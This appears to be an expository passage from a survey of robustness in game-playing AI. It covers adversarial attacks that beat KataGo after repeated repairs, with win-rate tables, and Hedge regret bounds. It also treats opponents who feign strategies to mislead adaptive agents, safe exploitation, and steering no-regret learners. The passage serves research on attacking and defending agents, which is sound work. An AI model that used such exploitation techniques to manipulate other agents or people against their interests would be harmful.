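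After nine rounds of repair, the final version of KataGo still lost 42% of its games at 65,536 visits to an attacker trained against it in the last round. A separate attacker, which had not trained against the intermediate versions and used less than 5% as much training computation as the repaired program, won 81% of games at 512 visits. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the repairs gave some protection when KataGo searched more. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. A developer with a fixed budget can therefore run only a few rounds, and each round supplies only a few examples from a very large class of attacks.

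Tseng and colleagues also tested whether the weakness came from the design of the network. Most strong Go programs used convolutional networks, which build their picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, and this might make large rings hard to recognise. They trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. They estimated that at 32,768 visits it played at about the level of the best humans, and it won two of three games against professionals. But it lost 78% of its games at 65,536 visits to a cyclic attacker trained against it. It also lost 2.5% of games at 512 visits to the original attacker, which had trained only against KataGo. The cause may instead be self-play, in which a program rarely faces an opponent that builds rings on purpose.

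*ResTNet* (2024), a mixed design that alternates transformer layers with the kind KataGo uses, gave more encouraging results. It greatly reduced the success rate of the existing cyclic attacker, which averaged 70.44% against the older design. A later version of the work, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), reports that the mixed network also won more often on a full-size board, taking 60.9% of games against a set of KataGo networks, compared with 53.6% for the older design. However, the original KataGo repair also did very well against the existing attacker until the attacker could train against it.

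The table shows the strongest published results that new attackers achieved at high levels of search after each repair or redesign.

| Defence | New attacker's win rate | Visits per move by the defending program |
|---|---|---|
| Rule against passing too early | 95.7% | 4,096 |
| Attacked positions in training, May 2023 network | 47% | 4,096 |
| Same, December 2023 network | 65% | 4,096 |
| Same, with more positions, May 2024 network | 56% | 65,536 |
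| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The win rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the attackers had different amounts of training. For example, the attacker that won 65% of its games started from the one that won 47% and trained further, so the rise doesn't mean that KataGo got worse during 2023. The repairs did increase the compute needed for an attack. The researchers who obtained the 47% result estimated very roughly that reaching 90% would take about 10,000 GPU-days, over four times as much as the original attack had needed.

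Making exploits harder to find protects an agent only until someone finds one. Tseng and colleagues report that a human expert could carry out several of the new attacks against the repaired programs by hand. Each repair forced the attackers to do more computing, but didn't necessarily make the resulting exploit too hard for people to use.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has changed a lot since May 2024, but nobody seems to have published an attack trained against a newer network. KataGo's training site lists a strong new network in March 2026 and a larger one in April, which became the site's highest-rated. By mid-2026, volunteers were still contributing about 130,000 practice games a week. If a few tenths of a percent of these still start from attacked positions, the network gets several hundred such games a week. That would help against familiar attacks, but the May 2024 network had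 received the same kind of training and still lost to a new attack.

KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), which contains the release notes up to May 2026, describes faster training methods and experimental support for transformers. The notes from 2025 and 2026 don't mention a fix for cyclic groups. Later in 2026, KataGo released transformer networks for general use. AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, switched to the strongest of them and said the new network misread complicated fights less often. A stronger network may also judge cyclic groups better, but the vision transformer's 78% loss rate is a good reason not to assume so.

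Shin Jin-seo's victory over KataGo in July 2026 is limited evidence of an unrepaired weakness, because the match conditions favored him. Shin, the world's top-ranked player, lost the first of three games and won the other two, according to a Korean newspaper report, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026). He started each game with a two-stone handicap, which the Chinese newspaper report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) equates to a lead of about 17 points. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and couldn't calculate during Shin's turns, while he had five hours per game plus extra time at the end.

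Shin changed his approach after the first game. In the second, he chose a long, complicated opening called the Flying Dagger, which settled a large part of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. KataGo's developers had added variations of this and other openings to its training. Shin won the second game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. He seems to have used his handicap well without any cyclic attack, but three games are too few to show how much he gained from adapting.

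Testing whether the newest networks are safer would require training a new attacker against a frozen copy, as Tseng and colleagues did. Playing the old attackers against them would take much less compute, but KataGo's May 2023 network passed that test and still lost 47% of games to a retrained attacker.

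## Agents that adapt while they play

An agent that learns from game to game can start to respond after its first loss, whereas repairs between sessions have to wait until somebody has found a weakness. Some learning algorithms guarantee a limit on how much any opponent can win from them, even one who knows the algorithm. In rock-paper-scissors, one of these algorithms soon has a better guarantee than the frozen 36/32/32 player. In large games the limits are usually too loose to help, and opponents can deceive an agent that tries to profit from what it has learned.

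### Regret and Hedge

Regret, the measure that Cepheus reduced in training, is the difference between what the best single strategy in hindsight would have earned and what the agent earned. Suppose an opponent throws rock 500 times, paper 300 times and scissors 200 times. Always throwing paper would have earned 500 − 200 = 300 points, more than always throwing rock or scissors, so an agent that earned 260 has a regret of 40. With a "no-regret" algorithm, the average regret per game approaches zero as the games go on, whatever the opponent does.

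Hedge, also known as multiplicative weights, is one of the simplest adaptive algorithms. *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1996) describes a version for repeated games. It chooses among *N* options as follows.

1. Give every option a weight of 1.
2. In each game, pick an option at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
3. After the game, work out what every option would have earned.
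4. Multiply each option's weight by exp(*η* × its payoff), where *η* is a small positive number called the learning rate. Then return to step 2.

For a match of 1,000 throws, a suitable learning rate is about 0.047. One rock from the opponent then raises the agent's probability of paper from 33.3% to 34.9%. After fifty rocks in a row, that probability is about 90%.

Guo, Mu and Yang (2024), in *Periodicity in Hedge-myopic system and an asymmetric NE-solving paradigm*, quote the standard bound on Hedge's regret after *T* games, which is √(*T* ln *N* / 2) for payoffs between 0 and 1. Payoffs between −1 and 1 cover twice the range, so the bound doubles to

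√(2*T* ln *N*).

The proof tracks the sum of the weights. It starts at *N* and finishes no lower than exp(*ηG*), where *G* is the best option's total payoff. Each game multiplies the sum by the average of exp(*η* × payoff), taken over the agent's own probabilities. For payoffs between −1 and 1, that average is at most exp(*ηa* + *η*²/2), where *a* is the agent's expected payoff in that game. If *A* is its expected total, then

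*ηG* ≤ ln *N* + *ηA* + *η*²*T*/2.

Dividing by *η* shows that the regret, *G* − *A*, is at most ln *N*/*η* + *ηT*/2. The first term is large when the learning rate *η* is low, because the agent is slow to drop bad options, and the second is large when *η* is high, because the agent overreacts to recent games. The sum is smallest when *η* = √(2 ln *N*/*T*), which gives the bound above.

In a two-player zero-sum game, low regret also protects the agent's payoff. An equilibrium policy would have averaged at least the value *v\** in every game. Since that policy is a mixture of single options, at least one of them would have earned *Tv\** or more in total. Hedge's expected total is therefore at least

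*Tv\** − √(2*T* ln *N*),

and its average approaches the value or something better. The agent never has to solve the game. Freund and Schapire point out that it doesn't even need to know the payoff table in advance, as long as it can see what each option would have earned.

### Learning against freezing in rock-paper-scissors

With three options, Hedge loses an average total of at most about 47 points over 1,000 throws and 148 over 10,000. Against an opponent who always throws paper, the 36/32/32 player loses an average of 40 points over 1,000 throws and 400 over 10,000. Hedge's figures in the table apply when its learning rate suits the length of the match.

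| Throws | Hedge: general limit on expected loss | Hedge: limit in rock-paper-scissors | Frozen 36/32/32 player: worst expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 7 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 47 | 23 | 40 |
| 1,370 | 55 | 27 | 55 |
| 10,000 | 148 | 74 | 400 |
| 100,000 | 469 | 234 | 4,000 |

By the general limit, the frozen player has the better guarantee for matches of up to about 1,370 throws, and Hedge has the better one after that. If the frozen policy's exploitability is *ε*, the two guarantees cross at

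*T* = 2 ln *N*/*ε*².

Halving the frozen policy's exploitability quadruples this number, just as it quadruples the number of games an opponent needs to confirm an edge. If the frozen policy loses at most 0.001 per throw on average, the adaptive agent has the better guarantee after about 2.2 million throws. The adaptive agent's guarantee never becomes better than that of an exact equilibrium policy.

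The general limit applies to any payoffs between −1 and 1, including ones an adversary chooses during play. Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2016) show in *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families* that such an adversary can force at least 94% of that limit when there are three options and the match is long. An opponent in rock-paper-scissors has less freedom, because each throw gives the agent's three options payoffs of 1, 0 and −1, which always sum to zero. The sum of the weights therefore never falls below its starting value of 3, so the ln *N*/*η* term drops out of the bound and the limit halves.

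An opponent can still make a small profit by cycling through rock, scissors and paper. After a rock, Hedge leans slightly towards paper, which loses to scissors. After the scissors, it leans towards rock, which loses to paper. This earns the opponent about *η*/3 points per throw, or 16 over 1,000 throws and 49 over 10,000.

The tighter limit lowers the crossing point to about 340 throws, but this game favors Hedge. Hedge starts with equal weights, which happen to be the equilibrium here and so the safest possible policy. An agent with a learning rate of zero would keep those weights and lose nothing. In most games, equal weights would be a poor policy to freeze.

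A learning agent also wins points that a frozen equilibrium policy would miss. Against the contest program that throws scissors 60% of the time, Hedge averages at least 400 − 47 = 353 points over 1,000 throws, while playing each throw a third of the time averages zero. Against the 36/32/32 player, Hedge is guaranteed at least 252 of the possible 400 points over 10,000 throws, without being told about the player's bias.

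Hedge's latest probabilities may still be a poor policy to freeze, as with the earlier learner that cycled from rock to paper to scissors. Guo and colleagues study an opponent that always plays the best reply to Hedge's current probabilities. In a class of games that includes rock-paper-scissors, if the learning rate is low enough, those probabilities eventually repeat in a cycle instead of settling at the equilibrium.

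### Why this doesn't scale to large games

The bound depends only on the logarithm of the number of options, but if each option is a complete policy, the number of options grows exponentially with the number of decisions. Limit hold'em has more than ten trillion decision points. Even a game with 1,000 decision points and two actions at each has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ deterministic policies, and no computer could store a weight for each. If one could, ln *N* would be about 693, so for about the first 1,386 games the bound would exceed the loss from losing every game and guarantee nothing. Matching a frozen policy with an exploitability of 0.04 would take about 870,000 games.

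Counterfactual regret minimization, the method behind Cepheus, avoids listing policies by keeping a separate score for each action at each decision point. It also needs to know what the untried actions would have earned. Brown and Sandholm explain that a program can work this out in self-play because it knows every player's strategy. It usually can't do this against a person. If a poker player folds, for example, the agent doesn't see that player's cards and can't tell what a smaller bet would have won.

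An agent that sees only its own result can still estimate the payoffs of the actions it didn't take. It divides the payoff of the action it took by the probability of taking it, and counts zero for the others. These estimates are right on average, but they vary widely. An action with a 2% probability is estimated at fifty times its actual payoff when the agent takes it, and at zero otherwise. The agent also has to keep trying actions that look bad, which may lower its payoff.

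Matches against people are also short. The Stratego match between Niemeijer and Ataraxos lasted 20 games. Over that many games, Hedge's limit would be 6.6 points, or a third of a point per game, even in a game with only three options.

An agent open to the public could learn from its games against all opponents together, since the regret bound holds no matter who chose the opposing moves. This would help it correct a mistake that thousands of people exploit. It would do little against the team that beat OpenAI Five ten times in a row, because those ten games made up only about 1/700 of the games played in Arena. The agent could keep a separate record for each opponent, but then it would have only a handful of games to learn from in each record.

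### Opponents who pretend

An agent can learn faster if it assumes more about its opponents. In opponent modelling, it uses their past moves to estimate their policies, then shifts towards a best response to the estimate. But the opponents may have made those moves to mislead it.

The simplified poker hand from earlier, in which only the first player knows whether her card is a winner, shows how few chips a player may need to give up for such a deception. Suppose the agent is the second player. Its equilibrium policy is to match two-thirds of bets and fold to the rest. The table gives the first player's average winnings in chips per hand.

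| | Agent matches two-thirds of bets | Agent matches every bet |
|---|---|---|
| She bets every hand | 1/3 | 0 |
| She bets only winners | 1/3 | 1/2 |

If she bets a hundred hands in a row, she is clearly bluffing with her losers. A modelling agent then starts to match every bet, which saves it a third of a chip per hand for as long as she keeps bluffing. But those hundred bets lose her nothing on average, because the equilibrium policy does equally well whether she bets every hand or only her winners. Once the agent has adapted, she bets only her winners and averages half a chip per hand, a sixth of a chip more than the value of the game.

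The agent will eventually detect that the opponent has stopped bluffing, and she can then start again. If the agent re-estimates her policy every hundred hands and plays the best response to the last hundred, an opponent who knows the schedule can change her play after each update, so the agent is always responding to a policy she has dropped. In rock-paper-scissors, she could beat this agent on every throw after the first hundred.

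A real change in the opponent's play harms an adapting agent as much as a feigned one. Small samples make the problem worse, because the agent may respond to an apparent tendency that was only luck. Brown and Sandholm wrote in 2019 that, outside small games, existing methods of exploiting opponents needed too many samples to compete with human ability. Libratus avoided the problem by not modelling its opponents.

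### Risking only what the opponent has given away

Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm's *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015) shows that an agent in a two-player zero-sum game can sometimes exploit an opponent without ever risking the value of the game. The agent starts with nothing to risk and can later risk only what it has gained from the opponent's mistakes.

Before each game, the agent chooses any policy *x*ₜ whose exploitability is no more than its balance. It can choose the one that would score highest against its model of the opponent. After the game it adds *u(x*ₜ*, y*ₜ*)* − *v\** to the balance, where *y*ₜ is what the opponent did. The most the agent can lose is its whole balance, so the balance never falls below zero. After *T* games, the agent's expected total is *Tv\** plus the balance, so it is at least *Tv\**. If the opponent was pretending, the agent loses its earlier gains and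 returns to its equilibrium policy.

When the agent calculates how much it can risk, it has to count its expected payoff, averaged over its own random choices, rather than its actual winnings. An agent that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability wins a third of its throws by luck. If it treated those points as available to risk, an informed opponent could win them back, while the agent's unlucky losses would remain.

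In the earlier version of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth throw that loses to the other three, an opponent who has mostly been throwing rock uses the fourth throw once, which raises the agent's balance to 1. The agent can now risk throwing paper with probability 1. If the opponent throws rock again, the balance rises to 2. If the opponent switches to scissors, the balance drops to 0 and the agent goes back to throwing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability.

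Ganzfried and Sandholm use "gifts" for moves like the fourth throw, mistakes that even a frozen equilibrium policy profits from. Except in trivial games, safe exploitation is possible only where gifts exist. Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has none, so the balance stays at zero, and a completely safe agent can't come out ahead on average against someone who always throws rock. In the small poker hand, showing a winner instead of betting it is a gift because it gives up two-thirds of a chip.

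Hidden cards make gifts harder to measure. When the agent folds without seeing the opponent's card, it can count only the smallest gift the opponent could have made.

The agent also needs an equilibrium policy to return to. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, Jeary and Turrini (2023) note that safe exploitation has succeeded in small games, where the equilibrium is typically known beforehand, but that the methods for computing an equilibrium don't extend to games as large as no-limit hold'em. An approximate equilibrium policy can be exploited even before the agent deviates from it, so the agent's guaranteed payoff is lower than it would be with an exact equilibrium.

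The agent in *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* keeps a set of strategies that, with high probability, contains the opponent's real one. Its expected payoff then stays above the game's value with high probability. This suits an opponent whose strategy is steady, because one who has just switched may be playing a strategy outside any set built from old games.

### Paying a set price

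A developer may be willing to accept some risk in return for larger winnings. Michael Johanson, Martin Zinkevich and Michael Bowling gave a way to price that trade in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (2007), which introduced the restricted Nash response. The agent solves a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model *ŷ* with probability *p* and can otherwise do anything. It therefore chooses *x* to maximize

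*p* × *u(x, ŷ)* + (1 − *p*) × min over *y* of *u(x, y)*.

When *p* is 0, the result is an equilibrium policy, and when *p* is 1, it is a best response to the model. For values in between, no other policy with the same exploitability earns more against the model.

For the scissors-heavy contest program, which throws rock and paper each 20% of the time, the calculation gives just three policies, apart from ties at the boundaries.

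| *p* | Agent's policy | Gain against the model | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.56 | Equal thirds | 0 | 0 |
| 0.56 to 0.83 | Rock 2/3, scissors 1/3 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Above 0.83 | Always rock | 0.40 | 1 |

The middle policy gets two-thirds of the available profit with a third of the risk. Over 100 throws, it would gain about 27 points if the model is right and could lose 33 if the opponent was pretending. Unlike safe exploitation, it works in a game without gifts, but the developer has to decide how far to trust the model, and a few dozen observed throws wouldn't justify a high *p*.

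A restricted Nash response has to be recomputed for the whole game whenever the model changes, which may be impossible during play. *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* applies the same kind of compromise during search, so the agent revises its strategy only for the part of the game it has reached, and its exploitability has an upper limit. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) argues that earlier strategies of this kind may not always be safe or increase the agent's profit, and proposes a new definition of safety for agents that adapt during play.

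### Steering a learner in a zero-sum game

An opponent who knows how an agent learns can choose moves now to influence what the agent does later. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) illustrates this with a goalkeeper who favours whichever side has been most worth covering. A kick to the left makes the goalkeeper more likely to dive left next time, whether or not it scores.

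In a zero-sum game, a learner's regret bound limits how much an opponent can gain by steering it. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that no opponent can average more than the value of the game against a no-regret learner, except by an amount per game that shrinks towards zero as play continues. A frozen policy with a weakness has no such limit, so an opponent who finds the weakness can keep exploiting it.

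In *No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026), an opponent who knows the learner's update rule can still take an amount that grows like √*T* from Hedge and related algorithms, which matches the growth of the regret bound. The opponent can earn part of this by repeating an equilibrium policy while the learner is still dropping bad options. In rock-paper-scissors, no option is bad against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, so that opponent earns exactly zero. An opponent who alternates between two slightly different mixtures does profit, because the learner is always adjusting to the previous one.

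Noisy results may not protect the learner, even though they hide the effect of each move. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis also ran 500 trials of 5,000 throws in which the learner saw only its own payoffs, and the alternating opponent's median profit stayed close to zero. But the mixtures in that test were so close to equal thirds that, at the usual learning rate, they would have earned only about 3 points even with full information. In *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, the √*T* growth survives random errors in the learner's records under certain conditions, even though the opponent never sees those errors. The opponent must know the update rule and predict the learner's average response.

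### Steering when interests partly agree

Outside zero-sum games, the learner's regret bound doesn't limit what the opponent can gain. Deng and colleagues give an example, shown below with 0.01 standing in for a small positive payoff. The first number is the steering player's payoff and the second is the learner's.

| | Learner picks left | Learner picks middle | Learner picks right |
|---|---|---|---|
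| She picks top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| She picks bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

If she froze her policy and let the learner reply, she could average at most 0. If she plays bottom more than half the time, his best reply is middle, which gives her −2. If she plays it half the time or less, she gets at most 0 whatever he picks.

She does much better by changing her policy partway. Suppose they play 10,000 games and the learner always picks the option with the highest total so far. She picks top for the first 5,000 games, after which left's total is 50, right's is 0 and middle's is −5,000. She then picks bottom for the rest. Left loses its lead after about 50 games, so he switches to right, and she gets 2 each game. Middle is now his best choice, but its total is so far behind that it only catches up at the very end. She averages about 0.99 a game. In the limit of long matches, the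 same plan works against Hedge and other algorithms that rarely pick an option whose total is far behind.

By the usual measure, the learner has no regret, because he ends with about 0 and no single option would have earned him more over the whole match. Yet he could have gained almost 5,000 by switching to middle in the second half. A stricter measure, swap regret, detects this by taking all the games in which he picked right and comparing his earnings with what another option would have earned in those games. Deng and colleagues prove that a steering player can get no more from a learner with no swap regret than she could from the best commitment. They add that no-swap-regret algorithms can be built from ordinary no-regret ones, and that a learner with only two options is protected even with an ordinary one.

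Freezing wouldn't necessarily have helped him. A learner frozen on right would give her 2 in every game.

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, prove that in games with mixed motives, unless P = NP, no efficient method can always find a steering plan that scores within a small fixed amount per game of the best one. In zero-sum games, it is easy to get close by playing the best reply to the learner's current probabilities each time. The hardness result concerns the most difficult games, so it offers little protection in a game like the one above, where two blocks of moves are enough. A third party may have stronger tools than moves alone, and *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023) studies one who can offer players payments and advice.

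### Language-model agents that keep records

Some recent game-playing agents use a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. They can adapt without new training by changing the model's input before each decision.

*SOM* (2026) has the agent build an explicit model of how an opponent makes decisions, then use it to predict the opponent's next action. The agent outperformed strong baselines in several games with different opponents, but this doesn't show how it would fare against someone who studies it and then switches strategy. The clearest frozen baseline would be the same agent with its record wiped after every game, tested against both steady and deceptive opponents.

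*SAGE* (2026) gives the model two estimates of the opponent's habits, one from all past games and one from recent games only, along with a strategy based on equilibrium. A gap between the estimates suggests that the opponent has changed, which could help the agent deal with deception. The recent estimate still takes some games to catch up, and the opponent can profit during that time if the agent has moved away from equilibrium.

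The agents in *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness* (2026) change more cautiously. Before adopting a revised skill, an agent compares it with the current one under identical conditions, against saved copies of its opponents' earlier strategies. It accepts the revision only if the estimated gain passes a threshold. In both environments tested, these agents made far fewer revisions than a baseline that revised after reflecting on its results, and play ended closer to equilibrium. The threshold filters out changes that only looked good by luck, but it can't catch a revision that does well against every saved strategy and loses to a new one, as happened with KataGo's repairs.
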